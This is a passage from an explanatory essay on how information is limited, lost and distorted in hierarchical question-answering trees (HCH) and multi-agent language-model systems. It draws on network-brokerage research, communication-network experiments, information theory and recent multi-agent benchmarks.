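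Studies of whole firms look more encouraging at first sight. Firms that connect otherwise separate partners have faster revenue growth, larger market shares and higher profits. In these studies, though, the firm is the broker, so they show once again that the broker gains. They don't show that the whole network of firms is better off, which is the comparison a tree's designer needs. The few results that bear on the network point both ways:

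- McEvily and Zaheer (1999) found that broker firms in regional clusters contributed less to the institutions their neighbours share, because they feared leaking what they knew.
- Fleming, Mingo and Chen (2007) found that collaborations built around a broker produced new patents but that the ideas then spread less.
- Owen-Smith and Powell (2004) found that when the dominant broker firms were committed to sharing information openly, the gains in innovation reached every member of the network and not only their direct partners.

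The last case is closest to an ideal parent, and it shows that a network's gains from its brokers depend heavily on what they choose to pass on.

Kwon and colleagues also conclude from several lines of research that brokerage works best when a group is closely connected inside and has many ties to the outside. Brokers are good at finding new combinations, but carrying them out takes the trust and cooperation of a close group. A tree has the outside ties but not the close group, because siblings are linked only through their parent. This matters less for a question about a delivery date, where there is nothing to carry out, than for software written in parts by several subagents, because the parts have to fit together.

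The reviewers also note that most of these studies look only at individuals or only at firms. Very few measure the broker's gain and the group's gain in the same setting, so the balance between them is still largely unknown.

### Brokers whose contacts are brokers

A child who splits her own question is also a broker, and she connects her parent to everything below her. Burt calls the human version *secondhand brokerage*, the advantage a person might get from knowing people who span structural holes. He tested it in 2007 on managers, bankers and analysts, and returned to it in *Reinforced structural holes* (2015). According to Kwon and colleagues, he found no gain either time beyond what people got from direct brokerage.

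If trees worked the same way, a root would benefit from combining her own children's answers but not from the combining her children had done, and building a deep tree would have little point. A plausible reason they don't is that knowledge passes more easily between copies of one worker than between human groups. Burt (2012), in *Network Structure of Advantage*, explains that knowledge becomes "sticky" inside a group as people develop jargon and stop spelling out what everyone around them already understands. A contact may understand what she hears in a distant group and still be unable to pass it on in a form her friends can use. Copies of one worker have no separate jargon, and a child's whole task is to put what she learned into a form her parent can use.

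Some studies did find gains from secondhand brokerage when the contacts had something new to offer and were willing to cooperate (Clement, Shipilov and Galunic 2018; Galunic, Ertug and Gargiulo 2012). Shah, Levin and Cross (2018) found gains under the same two conditions when a person's contacts had *closed* networks. So the shape of the network two steps away seems to matter less than whether the person one step away has something new and wants to share it. A child in HCH wants to share by design, and whether she has something new depends on how her parent split the question. These studies give only modest support for deep trees, because they measured how well the person at the near end performed, not whether the information arrived intact.

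### A boss on the far side of a hole

The human tie most like the one between parent and child is what Burt calls *bridge supervision*, in which the tie between a manager and her boss bridges separate social worlds. In *Bridge supervision* (2022), Burt and Song Wang found that managers in this situation leave the boss out of their discussions about work and are guarded about showing emotion. Brokerage was as strongly associated with pay and good ideas for these managers as for others.

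Jannace and Burt (2024), in *Contingent bridge supervision*, repeated the test among human-resources managers, a close-knit population in which a boss is more likely to know her subordinate's colleagues. They still found separation, though the evidence was weaker, and again it did not affect the managers' performance. They say their data allow only limited conclusions about cause.

Every link in a tree is an extreme form of bridge supervision, since a parent and child have no contacts in common. These results are mildly reassuring, because they suggest that people can work well for a boss who knows none of their colleagues. But those managers could leave the boss out of discussions because they had colleagues to talk to instead, and a child has none. The performance measured was also the subordinate's own, so we can't tell from either result whether a boss who was left out still understood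 the work well enough to combine it with someone else's, as a parent must with every answer she receives.

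## Can a parent take in everything its children return?

A parent can only combine answers that fit in its limited context. Ought states this limit in minutes. For a language model, it is a number of tokens, the word fragments the model reads and writes, each roughly three quarters of an English word.

### Twenty-five answers and one reader

Suppose every worker can handle 8,000 tokens and reserves 2,000 of them for instructions, thinking and the answer, which leaves 6,000 for reading. If the root asks 25 leaves and each returns 400 tokens (about 300 words), the answers total 10,000 tokens, so the root can read only 15 of the 25 answers.

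The root could ask for shorter answers, of 240 tokens each, or add a layer of five middle parents between itself and the 25 leaves. Each middle parent would read five 400-token answers (2,000 tokens) and send up 400 tokens of its own. Every parent would then stay within the limit, but the root would read only 2,000 tokens in all, or about 80 for each leaf. If each leaf had read 6,000 tokens of documents, the leaves would have read 150,000 tokens in total, and the root would see one token for every 75 they read.

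The middle parents in this tree could send longer reports, since the root uses only a third of her reading space. If each sent up 1,200 tokens, she would read 6,000, or 240 per leaf, which is the most she can read in one sitting. Adding layers lets more people work on the question but doesn't raise this limit. With N leaves, she can read at most 6,000/N tokens per leaf, so a tree with a thousand leaves gives her six tokens for each.

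| Arrangement of 25 leaves | Root must read | Tokens per leaf | Pairs of leaves that meet below the root |
|---|---|---|---|
| No middle layer, 400-token answers | 10,000 (too many) | 400 | 0 |
| No middle layer, 240-token answers | 6,000 | 240 | 0 |
| Five middle parents, 400-token answers | 2,000 | 80 | 50 |
| Five middle parents, 1,200-token answers | 6,000 | 240 | 50 |

The last column matters because the mistake about Schedule B came from a pair of answers, neither of which was wrong alone. Twenty-five leaves form 25 × 24 / 2 = 300 pairs. Each of the five middle parents sees ten pairs, or 50 in total. The other 250 can be compared only at the root, after the leaf and then the middle parent have compressed the contents. If the root assigned leaves to middle parents at random, the contract child and the email child would have a one in six chance of sharing a middle parent. The root can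 improve those odds by grouping documents that seem related, if it guesses correctly which ones are.

The root may have room to read two answers but not to compare them. If she used all 2,000 of her reserved tokens to check the 300 pairs, she would have fewer than seven tokens per pair. In practice she will look for obvious conflicts and follow up a few of them.

Reading the answers one at a time doesn't remove the limit. In Ought's preferred design, a new worker takes over the parent's notes after each subquestion, so 25 successive parents could together read all 10,000 tokens. But the last parent knows only what is in the notes, which have to fit into her 6,000 tokens along with anything else she reads.

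These numbers are small for current language models. In a window of 200,000 tokens, the same 25 answers would take up 5 percent, and the tree would not need a middle layer. The limit would then apply only with more children, or when each child returns a long report. In a tree of people who have fifteen minutes each, it applies almost immediately.

### What an extra layer costs

Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, turn this arithmetic into a general theory. They compare a star, in which every worker reports directly to one reader; a chain, in which each worker hands a message to the next; and a tree with several layers. If a reader can take in W tokens and each message has m, it can read at most W/m messages, rounded down. With W = 6,000 and m = 400, a star is limited to 15 leaves, regardless of budget. A tree with b children per parent and L layers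 below the root has b^L leaves, which is 225 for two layers of fifteen and 3,375 for three.

Adding a middle layer of parents uses fairly few extra tokens. Liu and colleagues count each message twice, because one worker writes it and another reads it. Sending 25 answers of 400 tokens each straight to the root would use 25 × 400 × 2 = 20,000 tokens. The tree with five middle parents sends 30 messages and uses 24,000 tokens, a fifth more. With fifteen children per parent, the middle layer of a 225-leaf tree adds only 15 messages, about 7 percent.

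The larger drawback is lost information. By the data-processing inequality, processing a message cannot add information about its subject. A root that could read every leaf's answer could therefore work out anything the parents in between would have reported. Liu and colleagues conclude that, without a limit on reading, the star is at least as good as any tree, so hierarchy is useful only as a way around that limit.

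That conclusion is right about information but doesn't account for limited thinking. The theorem assumes a reader that can draw every inference from what it reads, and a root with 2,000 tokens for thinking cannot. A middle parent that uses its own 2,000 tokens on five answers may find something the root would have missed in the same five. So there can be a second reason for a middle layer, even when the root has room for every answer.

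Message length involves another trade-off, because longer messages are more likely to be understood but a parent has room for fewer of them. Liu and colleagues study this with a simple task in which every leaf answers a yes-or-no question and each parent passes on the majority view of her children. They measure a worker by her *bias*, which is 0 if she is right half the time and 1 if she is always right. A worker who is right 55 percent of the time has a bias of 0.1. If messages are sometimes misread, the bias shrinks by a factor γ below 1, and taking a majority raises it again.

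For five children with independent errors, a majority vote multiplies a small bias by 1.875. Each layer improves the answer if 1.875 × γ is more than 1, which requires parents to misread fewer than about 23 percent of messages. If the leaves are right 55 percent of the time and parents misread nothing, the middle parents are right 59 percent of the time and the root 67 percent. If parents misread 30 percent of messages, the middle parents are right about 54 percent of the time and the root about 53, and with more layers the answer approaches a coin toss. This sudden change from growth to decay is the phase transition in the title. Shared mistakes make the threshold harder to reach, and if all five children always err together, voting adds nothing.

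A tree also has to beat a single worker with the same total budget. Suppose one worker's bias grows as her compute to the power β, and the tree's bias grows as its number of leaves to the power s. Splitting a fixed budget among more leaves makes each leaf weaker, but Liu and colleagues show that, as long as the tree is still improving, it helps exactly when s is greater than β. For five-way majorities without misreading or shared mistakes, s is log 1.875 / log 5, or about 0.39. If quadrupling a worker's compute doubles her bias, β is 0.5, so it is better to give the whole budget to one worker.

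Liu and colleagues tested these boundaries only in simulations that follow their own assumptions, and they cite benchmarks by Kim and colleagues (2025) as evidence about real systems. The voting task is also a poor model of the trees discussed here, where leaves answer different questions about different material. Twenty-five workers voting on whether the supplier was late could all read the main timetable and all miss Schedule B. A designer can use the threshold to judge when repeating a question through several layers makes the answer more reliable. The limit of W/m messages applies to any tree, because it depends only on counting.

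### The person in the middle of a wheel

Psychologists measured the load on a central person decades before language models existed. Alex Bavelas devised experiments at MIT around 1950 in which he controlled who in a small group could write to whom. His student Harold Leavitt ran the best-known one and reported it in *Some Effects of Certain Communication Patterns on Group Performance* (1951).

Leavitt seated five men around a table with partitions between them, so they could communicate only by passing notes through slots. Each man had a card with five of six possible symbols, and the group had to find the one symbol that appeared on all five cards. Leavitt opened and closed slots to make four patterns. In the *wheel*, four men could write only to the fifth. In the *chain*, the men formed a line. The *Y* was a chain with a fork at one end, and in the *circle* each man could write to his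 two neighbours. Five groups worked in each pattern for fifteen rounds. Every pattern except the circle is a tree.

| Pattern | Fastest correct round (average) | Errors per group in the last eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 32 seconds | 0.6 |
| Y | 35 seconds | 0.0 |
| Chain | 53 seconds | 2.8 |
| Circle | 50 seconds | 7.6 |

The wheel and the Y did well on a task that gave the man in the middle little to take in. Each card lacked one symbol, and the common symbol was the one that no card lacked, so a man could report his whole card by naming its missing symbol. In the wheel, the central man was a bottleneck in the sense that everything went through him, but he needed only four such notes and his own card to find the answer and send it out.

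Marvin Shaw, another psychologist, found that the advantage disappeared with harder problems. In one, a company was moving offices, and each group member knew different facts about how much furniture it had and how much of each kind one truck could carry. The central person had to collect the quantities, match them to the capacities and do the arithmetic while answering questions. In a 1964 review, *Communication Networks*, Shaw tallied comparisons between centralised networks such as the wheel and decentralised ones such as the circle. Centralised groups were faster in 14 of 18 comparisons on simple problems, but decentralised groups were faster in all 18 on complex problems. Centralised groups made more errors in six of ten comparisons on complex problems and in none of ten on simple ones.

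Shaw's explanation was *saturation*, a term he introduced with J. C. Gilchrist and L. C. Walker in 1954 for the total demand that incoming and outgoing messages place on one position. On this account, a central person is quick until the load exceeds what one person can handle, and then the whole group waits. This fits the token arithmetic well, except that a person's performance gets worse as the load rises, with no sharp limit at which the sixteenth answer fails to fit.

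Shaw also thought that part of the effect arose because people at the edge of a wheel disliked having so little freedom to act, worked less well, and were less willing to accept the central person's answer. A child in HCH is a copy of her parent and has no reason to resent the arrangement, so Shaw's 18 comparisons probably overstate how badly a tree would cope with complex problems. Several of the comparisons also come from the same study, so they aren't 18 independent experiments.

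Harold Guetzkow and Herbert Simon suspected that the communication patterns differed mainly in how easily a group could get organised. In *The Impact of Certain Communication Nets upon Organization and Performance in Task-Oriented Groups* (1955), they gave Leavitt's symbol task to 56 groups of five students for twenty rounds. Fifteen groups used the wheel, 21 used the circle and 20 used an "all-channel" pattern, in which everyone could write to everyone. Between rounds, the students had up to two minutes to write to each other about how to divide the work.

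On this easy task, the wheels were fastest overall, the circles slowest, and the all-channel groups in between. All 15 wheels settled into a hierarchy with one person collecting the information. So did 17 of the 20 all-channel groups, whose members were free to talk to anyone, but only 3 of the 21 circles. Once an all-channel group had organised itself this way, its best rounds were about as fast as a wheel's. The wheels were faster than these groups overall because they didn't have to spend time working out the arrangement.

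The designer of an amplification tree gets the same advantage by assigning the roles in advance. But a group that organises itself can also reorganise when the central person falls behind, and the children in a tree cannot. If a parent has too much to read, only she can reduce the load, by asking for less or by adding a layer, and both reduce what she learns about each child's work. The experiments by Leavitt and by Guetzkow and Simon also provide little evidence about deeper trees, because the wheel has no second layer, the chain has only two people in its second layer, and the Y has only one. They also measured the time until everyone in the group had the answer, whereas in a tree only the root needs it.

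### When the orchestrator loses track

An orchestrator can fail long before its context is full. In *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced the causes of failure in four kinds of language-model system, used for writing research reports, coding, operating a web browser, and answering questions from retrieved documents. The orchestrator caused a large majority of all failures, and the subagents caused 32.4 percent.

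That share alone doesn't show that the orchestrator was overloaded. The orchestrator takes part in every step, while a subagent works only when called, so the orchestrator has more chances to fail. Its failures would also include both bad plans and good plans that it forgot halfway through.

To isolate the effect of load, Zhu and colleagues looked at how sure an orchestrator was about which subagent to call next. At each step it gives every subagent a probability of being the right choice, and they calculate the entropy of those probabilities, a measure of uncertainty in bits. With seven subagents, entropy is 0 if the orchestrator is certain, 1 if it is torn equally between two of them, and log₂ 7 = 2.81 if it has no idea. They then describe how the average entropy changes over time t with the equation

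H(t) = A e^(−gt) sin(wt + φ) + c ln(t + 1) + H₀

The first term represents progress on the task. It swings up and down as the orchestrator explores and settles on a course, and the swings die away at a rate g. The second term represents the growing context. Every subagent's output goes into the same record, so the orchestrator has to work through more and more text. The coefficient c measures how badly this affects a given model. H₀ is the uncertainty that remains regardless of the task.

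If the equation is right, much of the harm from a growing context comes early. The logarithm reaches about 3.0 at step 20 and has passed half of that by step 4. An orchestrator could perform worse before it nears its limit, so the 6,000 tokens in the example would be an upper bound on what a parent can use well.

The physics vocabulary makes the equation sound better supported than it is. Zhu and colleagues borrow the first term from the motion of a damped spring and the second from diffusion, by analogy. The curve has six adjustable parameters and runs last at most 20 steps, so a good fit would not rule out many other explanations. The logarithm also grows without limit, while the entropy of seven choices cannot exceed 2.81 bits, so the equation can at best describe a limited number of steps.

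The 679 test tasks were generated backwards from the answer so that the correct steps were known. In one, the answer is 23 March 1942, the birthday of the film director Michael Haneke. The orchestrator has to have one subagent recognise the film *The White Ribbon* from an image, another find its director, and another look up when he was born. The tool outputs were synthetic, and each step had a check. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several open models each served as orchestrator, with subagents that ran on GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

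Models that reason at length did very well on isolated tasks but often failed as orchestrators. Zhu and colleagues call this the "Reasoning Trap" and blame it on "context squeezing", in which the model's reasoning competes for context space with everything else it needs. In the example above, a parent that used 5,000 tokens for thinking instead of 2,000 would have 3,000 left for its children's answers. Newer models may handle this better, and clearing old reasoning out of the context should reduce the problem.

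These orchestrators differ in an important way from a parent that receives all its answers at once. They call subagents one after another, each result stays in the record, and their hardest decision is which subagent to call next. The parent has to combine its answers, which this study barely tests. The study is most informative about strong HCH and about parents that ask their questions in turn, since they too have to remember why they asked each one.

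### Does free labour help the person at the top?

Critics of HCH raise a difficulty unrelated to the volume of answers. They point out that the person asking the top question can only approximate in words what she wants. If her wording doesn't convey it, nobody below can correct the mistake, because they have only her words to check against. She is also the only one who can tell whether the final answer meets her need, so on this view delegation cannot remove her as a bottleneck.

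In the delivery example, a tree can give a correct answer and still fail the buyer if it misunderstands why she asked whether the supplier delivered on time. She might want to claim a penalty, in which case Schedule B settles the matter. If she is deciding whether to use the supplier again, it may matter more that the goods came two weeks after the date both sides first had in mind.

Defenders of HCH reply that the comparison with human bureaucracies is misleading, because a company's members have different interests and every extra coordinator costs a salary, while the workers in HCH all want the same thing and, in the ideal tree, work for free. The root could pass her question unchanged to many independent teams, and have others criticise their work, look for ambiguities and combine the best results. The tree could spend 99 percent of its effort on catching mistakes, which no company could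 afford.

Shared interests remove some of the trouble, such as people exaggerating their contribution or hiding what they know. But colleagues with the same goal still have to send and read messages to find out what each of them knows and what a task would require of the others.

Free labour can do more than this suggests, because it can change what the root reads. Ten thousand workers could examine all 300 pairs of answers among the 25 leaves, find the two answers that conflict, and send up a paragraph about Schedule B. The root would need perhaps 100 of her 6,000 tokens to read it. The limit on her reading hardly matters in that case, because most pairs are unrelated and the work lies in finding the ones that aren't. But the workers first need the answers to compare, and in a strict tree only a parent can provide them, by copying them into new questions or sending pointers.

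For some problems, no paragraph-long report can tell the parent what she needs to know. If the right decision depends on forty considerations that all affect one another, a summary of three of them describes a different problem, and adding workers only produces better summaries. In the extreme case, each worker in the tree acts as a single transistor, and together they run a computer program. With enough workers, the tree can compute anything a computer can, and the root only has to read the output. But she has to get the program from somewhere, and she has no more insight into how the tree reached its answer than she would with an ordinary computer, so the extra workers don't help her judge the result.

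Extra workers help less with working out what the top question means. They can list the ambiguities and ask the root about them, but if each question and reply takes 100 tokens, 60 of them will fill her reading space and leave no room for the answer. Sharing her character with the workers helps more. A copy of the buyer knows how she uses the phrase "on time", what she thinks is fair, and which mistakes she would mind most, so it could settle most of the sixty questions without asking. But the copy doesn't know what the buyer learned this morning and left out of her question, such as that the supplier's contract is up for renewal.

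She can often get around this by answering both versions. "On time under the contract, two weeks later than first agreed" takes a dozen words and lets the buyer use whichever half is relevant. This works for two or three readings of a question but becomes impractical with dozens, because each reading uses some of the root's 6,000 tokens.

The critics are therefore right that free labour cannot increase how much the one reader at the top can take in, or supply a purpose that she never wrote down. Their claim that this makes her a serious bottleneck is less certain, because it depends on how much of the answer can be stated briefly and how much of her purpose a copy could guess. She might be a severe bottleneck for a question about what her company should do in the next ten years, but hardly one for a question about a delivery date.

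## What is lost or distorted when findings pass through the parent?

Even a parent who can read long reports can miss information she needs, because each child decides what to report before anyone has compared the children's findings. A puzzle with two coin tosses shows how much can be lost this way.

### Two facts that mean nothing apart

Two siblings each toss a fair coin and write down 1 for heads or 0 for tails. The parent's question is whether the results differ. The answer is the *exclusive-or* of the bits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match.

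Suppose the first child has a 1. The answer is then 0 if her sibling has a 1, and 1 if her sibling has a 0. Both are equally likely, so after seeing her own bit she still gives the answer even odds. The same is true of her sibling.

Information theory describes this with *mutual information*, I(Y; X), which is how much learning X reduces uncertainty about Y. Let Y be the answer and A and B the two bits. The uncertainty about Y starts at one bit. Learning A alone leaves it at one bit, so I(Y; A) = 0, and likewise I(Y; B) = 0. Learning both removes all of it, so I(Y; A, B) = 1.

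Suppose one child holds digit A, the other holds digit B, and neither digit alone gives any information about the answer. If the parent asks each child to report whatever bears on the answer, a careful and honest child will conclude that she has nothing to report. The parent gets two empty replies and has to guess, although each child needed to send only one digit. The value of a finding depends on what its reader already knows. A gives a whole bit of information about the answer to someone who has B, but the child who holds A can't see B.

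The problem gets worse with more children. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), a framework for comparing multi-agent systems fairly, gives a three-bit version in which any two bits together provide no information about the answer. A parent with two of the bits is therefore no better off than a parent with none. She can't work towards the answer by following up the most promising report, because no report looks promising until she has all three.

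A parent that knows how the children's findings fit together can ask each child for that child's piece. Information is lost when the parent doesn't know this, and it often doesn't yet when it splits a hard question.

Suppose a company wants to know whether it might need a large sum at short notice this year. One child reads a loan contract that lets the lender demand full repayment if the company's credit rating falls below a certain grade. Another reads letters from the rating agency, which cut the rating to just below that grade in May. The contract child sees one conditional clause among forty and no sign that the condition applies. The ratings child sees a small downgrade that the agency describes as a precaution. Each could reasonably leave its fact out of its report, but together the two facts mean that the whole loan may fall due.

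Real cases are usually milder than the puzzle. Suppose one company in ten has such a clause, one in ten suffers such a downgrade, and the two are independent. The chance of both is initially 1 in 100. The child who finds the clause should raise that to 1 in 10, so unlike the child with the coin, she has some reason to mention it. But many of the other thirty-nine clauses may seem about as worth mentioning, and she has to rank them without knowing about the downgrade, which would put this clause at the top.

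### The data processing inequality

The result from information theory that nothing is gained by processing a message can be put exactly. Let Y be the correct answer, C all the evidence, and M a message that somebody writes after seeing C. As long as the writer has no other source of information about Y,

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

This is the *data processing inequality*. The two sides are equal if the message keeps everything in the evidence that bears on the answer. In the coin puzzle, C is the pair of bits and I(Y; C) is 1. If both children report their bits, I(Y; M) is also 1, and if neither does, it is 0. The inequality allows both outcomes because it limits only the most a parent can learn from the children's reports. How much the parent does learn depends on what the reports contain.

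Tran and Kiela (2026) apply this to error rates in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. The lowest error rate achievable with the full evidence is never higher than the lowest achievable with only the children's messages. A single agent with all the evidence could write the same messages to itself, apply the parent's best rule for turning them into an answer, and be right exactly as often. It might also do better with a rule that uses the evidence directly.

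The test used two sets of questions that require several facts in sequence, such as finding a person through a place and then a date through the person. Four language models (Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro) answered the questions alone or in one of five multi-agent arrangements. Every arrangement had the same total budget of *thinking tokens*, which include intermediate reasoning but not prompts or final answers. The arrangement most like an amplification tree has parallel subtasks, in which a planner splits the question, workers answer the parts without seeing each other's work, and an aggregator combines the results.

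| Thinking tokens | One agent | Parallel subtasks | Sequential steps | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 32.2% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 36.9% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 39.9% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

These are average accuracies over the four models and both sets of questions. With 100 tokens, the models hardly reasoned. From 500 tokens upwards, the single agent was best or statistically tied with the best, though some gaps are small. However, debate often scored higher when Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the harder set.

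Tran and Kiela also examined 124 of the harder questions that, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent answered correctly and the sequential multi-agent system got wrong. In 23 of them, the right answer appeared somewhere in the workers' reasoning but was lost before the end. In the other 101 it never appeared. The sequential system had considered about twice as many people, places and things and had drifted away from the question. So the loss of a finished answer between the workers and the final output explains under a fifth of these failures. The rest could include lost intermediate facts, which Tran and Kiela didn't count, or workers who lost sight of what the question required.

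### When the inequality applies to a tree

A single agent's advantage depends partly on both systems having the same computing budget. Many reported gains from multi-agent systems come from comparisons with a single attempt by one model, which uses far less computation. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine published studies and found 123 comparisons in which the multi-agent system beat a single attempt. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single model could also sample several answers.

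The other condition is that the single agent uses its whole context well. A model that loses track of a long text works in effect from a damaged copy of C, and the inequality doesn't cover a comparison between a damaged copy and messages written from the original. Tran and Kiela tested this with Qwen3-30B by corrupting the text it received. The single agent was still ahead when they replaced 30 percent of the tokens with random ones, but at 70 percent the sequential system was clearly better. The same happened when they masked tokens. When they deleted tokens or added irrelevant sentences, the single agent kept a small lead even at the heaviest level.

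An amplification tree fails both conditions by design. Its workers are free or cheap, so nobody holds the total budget equal, and it assumes that no worker can hold the full evidence. In the tree with 25 leaves, the documents came to 150,000 tokens and each worker could read 6,000. Tran and Kiela's argument compares the tree with an agent that holds all of C, which no agent in this tree can do. The root could instead read 4 percent of the documents directly. That 4 percent and the children's reports are both incomplete versions of C, and the inequality doesn't determine which is better. In the coin puzzle, reading one of the two bits gives the root no information about the answer, but two good reports are enough to work it out.

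A language model with a 200,000-token window could often hold all the documents, so a designer who splits them among subagents gives up the option of having one model read them together. How much is lost depends heavily on the type of task.

### Hidden profiles

Psychologists have studied groups in the position of the two children since 1985, when Garold Stasser and William Titus published *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*. Groups of students chose among candidates for a post. Some facts about the candidates went to every member and others to only one. Stasser and Titus distributed the facts so that each member's own set made the best candidate look worse than he was, and only the pooled facts showed his merits, an arrangement called a *hidden profile*. The groups could talk freely, but they mostly discussed what everyone already knew and often chose the wrong candidate.

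Part of the loss is a matter of probability. Suppose four people each independently mention any fact they know with probability 0.4. A fact that only one of them knows comes up with probability 0.4, while a fact that all four know comes up with probability 1 − 0.6⁴, or 0.87. Likewise, a parent who reads four reports will very likely learn what appears in all four and will often miss what appears in only one.

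The students also had preferences before they started talking, and people tend to bring up facts that support a view they already hold. A child in a tree has less of this problem, because its question is usually about one document and doesn't call for a verdict on the whole question. The children can't correct each other as the students could, but the students seldom did.

Language models also do badly on such problems. *Consilience* (2026), a paper about controlling communication between agents, reports that Li, Naito and Shirado built HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks, and ran it on 15 models from four families. The agents often agreed on a wrong answer even though they had enough information between them to answer correctly, and neither model size nor general reasoning ability reliably predicted which groups would succeed. In a smaller experiment for *PACE*, agents who debated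 with the evidence divided among them did worse than random guessing among the four options, presumably because the evidence that everyone could see favoured a wrong option.

### TeamGym

The most detailed evidence about what gets lost comes from Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), whose *TeamGym* environment tests teams of language models on decisions drawn from contracts, tax cases, company filings, medical papers and software. For each problem, they identified a set of facts that together settle the answer but leave it open if any one is missing. This makes every problem somewhat like the coin puzzle, although a single fact can still hint at the answer. They checked that GPT-5.5 could solve each problem at least once when it had all the facts.

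Eight models then worked under three conditions. In the first, one model received all the facts. In the second, each participant received one fact, and a coordinator questioned the participants one at a time and made the decision, much as a parent in an amplification tree might question its children. In the third, the participants had to find the facts in documents they received.

Success fell by an average of 22.9 percentage points when the facts were spread across a team instead of held by one model, and by a further 19.9 points when the participants had to find the facts in documents. The first drop is a fairly clean measure of the loss from passing facts to the coordinator and combining them, because the facts and problems were the same in both cases. The second is harder to interpret, because a single model reading all the documents would also have missed some of the facts.

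One cause of the loss was that the coordinator asked for too little. Park and colleagues took 59 finance problems and gave one participant all the needed facts except one. They compared the coordinator with round robin, in which participants take turns responding to the whole problem and a separate model reads everything and decides. Round robin scored 17.8 points higher when each participant held one fact, and 31.4 points higher when one participant held nearly all of them. The coordinator let 99.2 percent of the participants with needed facts speak. But it knew only roughly what each participant covered, so it asked for one thing, and the participant who held several facts answered the question and left out the rest.

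Park and colleagues confirmed this with a replay that kept the same speakers in the same order and changed only the wording. The extra disadvantage from concentrating the facts was 15.5 points in this replay. It shrank to 5.9 points when the question also listed the topics of the participant's evidence and asked for evidence on each. When they replaced the question with "It is your turn to contribute", the disadvantage disappeared.

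The delivery example failed similarly, because the contract child had read the annex but the parent had asked her only for the date. A parent therefore filters findings twice, when she words the question and when she decides what to use from the answer.

TeamGym also has evidence against having a parent ask every child for everything. In 44 tax problems, some participants held none of the needed facts. When these participants also received documents, and everyone responded at once, success fell from 69.7 to 22.5 percent. Park and colleagues then deleted those participants' messages and had the same model decide again, and success rose from 21.2 to 68.9 percent. The useful messages had already been there, but the others had obscured or contradicted them, though the experiment doesn't show which.

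Longer messages also help only up to a point. For GPT-5.5 on two sets of legal problems, increasing the maximum message length from 32 to 128 tokens raised the success rate from 55.3 to 78.6 percent, but a further increase to 256 added nothing. At least on these problems, most of what a short report leaves out fits into about a hundred words.

Training can change the coordinator's habits more easily than its results. Park and colleagues trained a small model in both roles and rewarded it only for the quality of the final decision. It learned to question every participant, which it had previously done in 81 percent of cases, and its score on contract problems rose from 12.0 to 22.4 percent. On a different set of merger agreements, it still questioned everyone, but its score rose only from 5.1 to 5.6 percent.

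### Loss with every message

A fact that a child does report can still be lost in any message along the way. Suppose each message includes it with probability 0.9. The fact reaches a sibling only if the child includes it in her answer and the parent includes it in her question to the sibling, which happens with probability 0.9² = 0.81. To reach a cousin, who shares only a grandparent, the fact has to go up two levels and down two, so it arrives with probability 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66.

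The figures are the same if nobody passes anything down and the two facts only have to meet somewhere above. Two siblings' facts meet at their parent if both reports keep them, which again has probability 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. Two cousins' facts meet at the grandparent if each is kept in two messages, which has probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. Only 50 of the 300 pairs of leaves in the 25-leaf tree are siblings, so a random pair of facts meets with probability about 0.68. If the answer needs one fact from each of five siblings, all five reach the parent with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

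Using a single survival rate for every fact is too simple, because people and models don't drop facts at random. Suppose half the facts look important and always survive, and the other half survive each message with probability 0.8. The average for the first message is still 0.9, but after four messages 70 percent of the facts remain, slightly more than with a single rate. Only 41 percent of the facts that looked unimportant are left. For most questions this is what a parent wants, but for a question like the one about the credit rating it is harmful, because the facts she needs are among those that look unimportant.

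### Retelling experiments

*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng et al., 2025) measured how fast language models lose facts when they pass a text along. In the main experiment, a model translated an English text of 100 to 200 words into another language and back 100 times. Another model then checked each factual claim against the original.

In one chain that went through Thai, the original story was about a lorry driver who was fined after his load of slabs fell off on a bend and wrecked a passing car. After ten rounds, a bus was fined instead. After fifty, the bus received compensation because a rock had hit it, and after a hundred, a small car received the compensation. Each version is a sensible news item, so a reader who sees only the latest one has no sign that anything is wrong.

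Translation chains through French, German or Dutch lost little per round, while those through Thai lost several times as much. In the hardest setting, with four intermediate languages and two models, the factual score fell to 0.05 out of 1 after ten rounds, or fifty translations. Mohamed and colleagues also told models to rephrase English texts while keeping the full meaning. Factual accuracy fell steadily and was still falling after a hundred steps.

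The amount lost depends on settings a designer controls. One is temperature, which sets how randomly a model picks each word. With the temperature near zero, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed level, as would happen if a few fragile facts disappeared early and the rest survived. At higher temperatures, accuracy kept falling. A prompt that forbade adding, omitting or changing anything also preserved more than a bare request to translate.

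A tree could lose more or less information than these chains. A fact in a tree with three layers passes through three messages on its way to the root, so what happens to a text after a hundred rounds hardly matters. But a translator tries to keep everything, whereas a child is supposed to condense, so it probably loses more in each step. Mohamed and colleagues used models with seven to nine billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and larger models may lose less. The experiments are better evidence that errors accumulate unnoticed than of how quickly they do so.

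The direction of the drift may matter as much as its speed. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* tracked properties such as toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length as texts passed along chains of models. The texts drifted towards *attractors*, states that a chain tends to approach from different starting points. These attractors were stronger under open-ended instructions than under constrained tasks, and stronger for toxicity than for length. Asking for "the main points" is a fairly open-ended instruction, so a parent who does this may get reports from her children that sound more alike than their source documents.

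### A supervisor as a relay

LangChain, which sells tools for building AI agents, measured the loss in a single relay in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Architectures* (Fu-Hinthorn, 2025), running GPT-4o on 100 simulated customer-service tasks for a shop. In the *supervisor* arrangement, a central agent delegated each task to a subagent and passed the reply to the customer. In the *swarm* arrangement, agents handed the conversation to one another, and the active agent answered the customer directly.

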